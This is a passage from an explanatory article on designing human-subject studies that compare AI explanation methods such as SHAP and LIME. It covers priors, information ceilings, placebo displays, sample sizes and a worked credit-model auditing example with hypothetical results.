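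It also depends on the *prior*, which is how common each situation is before anyone looks at the display. The ideal reviewer in the example knows that 30% of answers are wrong, but a real reviewer might believe that only 10% are. With that belief, the reviewer would conclude that an answer marked by the weaker flag has only a 31% chance of being wrong, and would reasonably accept it. This reviewer would read the flag perfectly and still get none of the gain. In many experiments, participants never learn the prior, so researchers may blame the display for a mistake about the model's overall accuracy.

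The hardest assumption to settle is what counts as information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation calculated from a case and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already sees both. For example, a SHAP chart would not help someone who could instantly extract all the information in a loan application and the model's prediction. Real loan officers can't do this, so the chart may help them, but a benchmark that includes the full application will be the same for every explanation method. To compare methods, researchers have to calculate what an ideal reader could learn from the explanation alone, which leaves out any help the explanation gives people in understanding the rest of the case.

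An ideal reader can also find information that no person would. In the bus experiment, one display showed only the average predicted arrival time. Every set of predictions happened to have a different average, so an ideal reader who knew the whole design could work out the full set from its average and score as well as with the most detailed chart. By contrast, Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical forecasting task in which the average temperature is always 5°C and only its uncertainty varies, so a display of the average is useless for deciding whether to spread salt against frost.

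Users also bring their own knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value of an AI's output alone from its value to someone who already knows part of the answer. A flag adds little if it mostly catches errors the reviewer would have caught anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures the possible gain relative to whichever scores higher alone, the AI or the person. If unassisted reviewers score 0.75, a score of 0.78 with the flag is an improvement of 0.03, not 0.08. Reviewers could also use their own knowledge to score above 0.80, because that is the ceiling for the flag alone.

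### Choosing a design

The designs below answer different questions, and a strong study will usually combine several.

| Design | What it can identify | What it cannot identify | Main cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed factors | Average effects of methods and displays, and moderation | Results for displays outside the study | Many groups of people | Methods have similar outputs |
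| Several displays for one method | How much display choice matters for that method | Whether another method is better | Design work | Improving an existing tool |
| Placebo display | Whether real content helps more than its appearance | Why real content failed to help | An extra group for each display | Any claim that an explanation helps |
| Simulated accuracy | Whether the content could support good answers | Whether people can use it | Computing time | Before recruiting anyone |
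| Displays tuned separately | Which finished tool works better | Whether the method or the design work made the difference | Repeated pilots for each tool | Outputs cannot share a display |

A study that crosses two methods with two displays needs four times as many participants to detect a change in one method's lead over the other between displays as it needs to detect an average lead of the same size. This is because the change is a difference between two differences, each estimated from half of the participants.

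Studying several displays of one method avoids much of the expense of testing several methods too. In *Interfaces for Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Mucha, Robert and colleagues (2021) proposed using estimation tasks to measure how different displays of LIME explanations change people's decisions. A developer who has already chosen LIME would need these results more than another comparison with SHAP.

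Comparing an explanation with a placebo can change how we interpret a clear success. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Compared with no explanation, highlighting words by their LIME scores raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so the intervals overlapped. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more closely. But random highlights can also mislead people, so an explanation may beat a placebo partly because the placebo did harm. Including a group that sees no explanation helps to detect this.

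Simulated accuracy measures how well an algorithm, in place of people, learns to answer the task from the explanations. It can save researchers from running an experiment that has no hope of showing a benefit. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations in a study of product reviews added almost no information to readers' own judgements. Those explanations had changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The study's researchers could have predicted this by first testing a small group without explanations.

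The same paper shows why a simulation cannot replace a test with readers. Guo and colleagues listed the most important autoencoder features of a language model and asked whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The information available to an ideal reader stopped growing after three features. But the actual reader, another language model (Qwen3-14B) standing in for people, improved its accuracy by 2 points with three features and by 4 points with five. The extra features contained little new information but seem to have made the existing information easier to use.

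Tuning each tool separately is fair only if each gets similar effort. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) describes interviewing users about graph-based explanations, improving the graph based on their answers, and comparing it with text and SHAP explanations in commonly used forms. This is a reasonable test of a new design, but the graph could do better because it was revised after interviews. Revising the text and SHAP explanations after similar interviews would make the comparison more informative.

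### A plan for comparing two tools

Suppose an auditing team wants to know whether SHAP or LIME is better for checking a credit model. A customer has complained that the model depends on the branch where people apply, which should not matter. To compare the two methods, researchers train two versions of the model, one that relies heavily on the branch and one that barely uses it. Each participant sees 24 refused applications with explanations, 12 from each version, and decides which version produced each refusal.

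Participants know about the suspected problem and the even split, which fixes the prior and makes the baseline 50%. They earn a bonus for each correct answer, which fixes the payoff.

#### Checking the information first

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers train one simple classifier to distinguish the two versions using only the SHAP values, and another using only the LIME values. When tested on new applications, the classifiers might reach 90% accuracy with SHAP and 80% with LIME. A better classifier might raise these estimates of the ceilings. If either figure were close to 50%, the researchers would look for a better method or task before spending money on displays.

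They then choose three displays that suit both methods: a bar chart, a table and a set of sentences. Each display shows every feature, because showing only the top three could remove the branch and lower the ceiling. One designer prepares the displays, with the same number of pilot sessions for SHAP and LIME.

The placebo version of each display shows a real explanation from a different, randomly chosen application, so it looks like a genuine explanation. Combining three kinds of content with three displays gives nine groups. A tenth group sees the applications without explanations.

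#### How many people

If people get about 70% of the answers right, chance alone gives individual scores over 24 cases a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Differences in skill might contribute another 8, for a combined standard deviation of about 12 (√(9² + 8²)). The pilot sessions should test this guess, because the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation.

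With 60 people in each of the ten groups, the study needs 600 participants. The table shows how large a true difference must be for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Comparison | People compared | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME, averaged over displays | 180 and 180 | 3.5 points |
| SHAP and placebo, averaged over displays | 180 and 180 | 3.5 points |
| Placebo and no explanation | 180 and 60 | 5.0 points |
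| Two displays of the same method | 60 and 60 | 6.1 points |
| Change in SHAP's lead between two displays | Four groups of 60 | 8.7 points |

The researchers name the first row as their main test in advance and treat the others as secondary, because giving every test equal weight would raise the risk of a false positive. VanNostrand and colleagues paid online participants an average of $5.07 for about 20 minutes. At that rate, 600 people would cost about $3,000 before fees. Professional auditors would cost far more, so a team might run the full design with online participants and repeat only the most important comparison with auditors.

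These figures apply to the three displays in the study. If SHAP's lead typically varied by 4 points from one display to another, the standard error for displays in general would be about 2.6 points instead of 1.3. Only testing more displays would reduce that error much.

#### Reading the results

Suppose the study produced the results below.

| Content | Ceiling | Bar chart | Table | Sentences | Average |
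|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 90% | 78% | 66% | 63% | 69% |
| LIME | 80% | 70% | 71% | 69% | 70% |
| Placebo | 50% | 51% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

SHAP and LIME practically tie on average, but SHAP leads by 8 points with bar charts and trails by 5 with tables. This 13-point change is well above 8.7 points, the smallest change the study can reliably detect. SHAP is the better choice for a team whose software already uses bar charts, and LIME is better for a team that has to send written reports.

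Relative to the ceilings, SHAP users captured 70% of the available gain with bar charts (28 of 40 points) but only about a third with sentences. LIME users captured between 63% and 70% with every display. Better sentences could therefore help SHAP users considerably, while improvements to LIME's displays would soon reach the limit of the information in its explanations.

If the team wants to buy a finished tool, it should compare SHAP and LIME using the best display for each, a bar chart for SHAP and a table for LIME, with new participants. Reusing the original scores would overstate how well both tools perform. Even if three displays are equally good, the best of three groups of 60 will score about 1.3 points too high on average by chance. A developer who tries three displays for a new method and only one for its competitor gives the new method that advantage. With about 90 new participants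 per tool, the final test would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.
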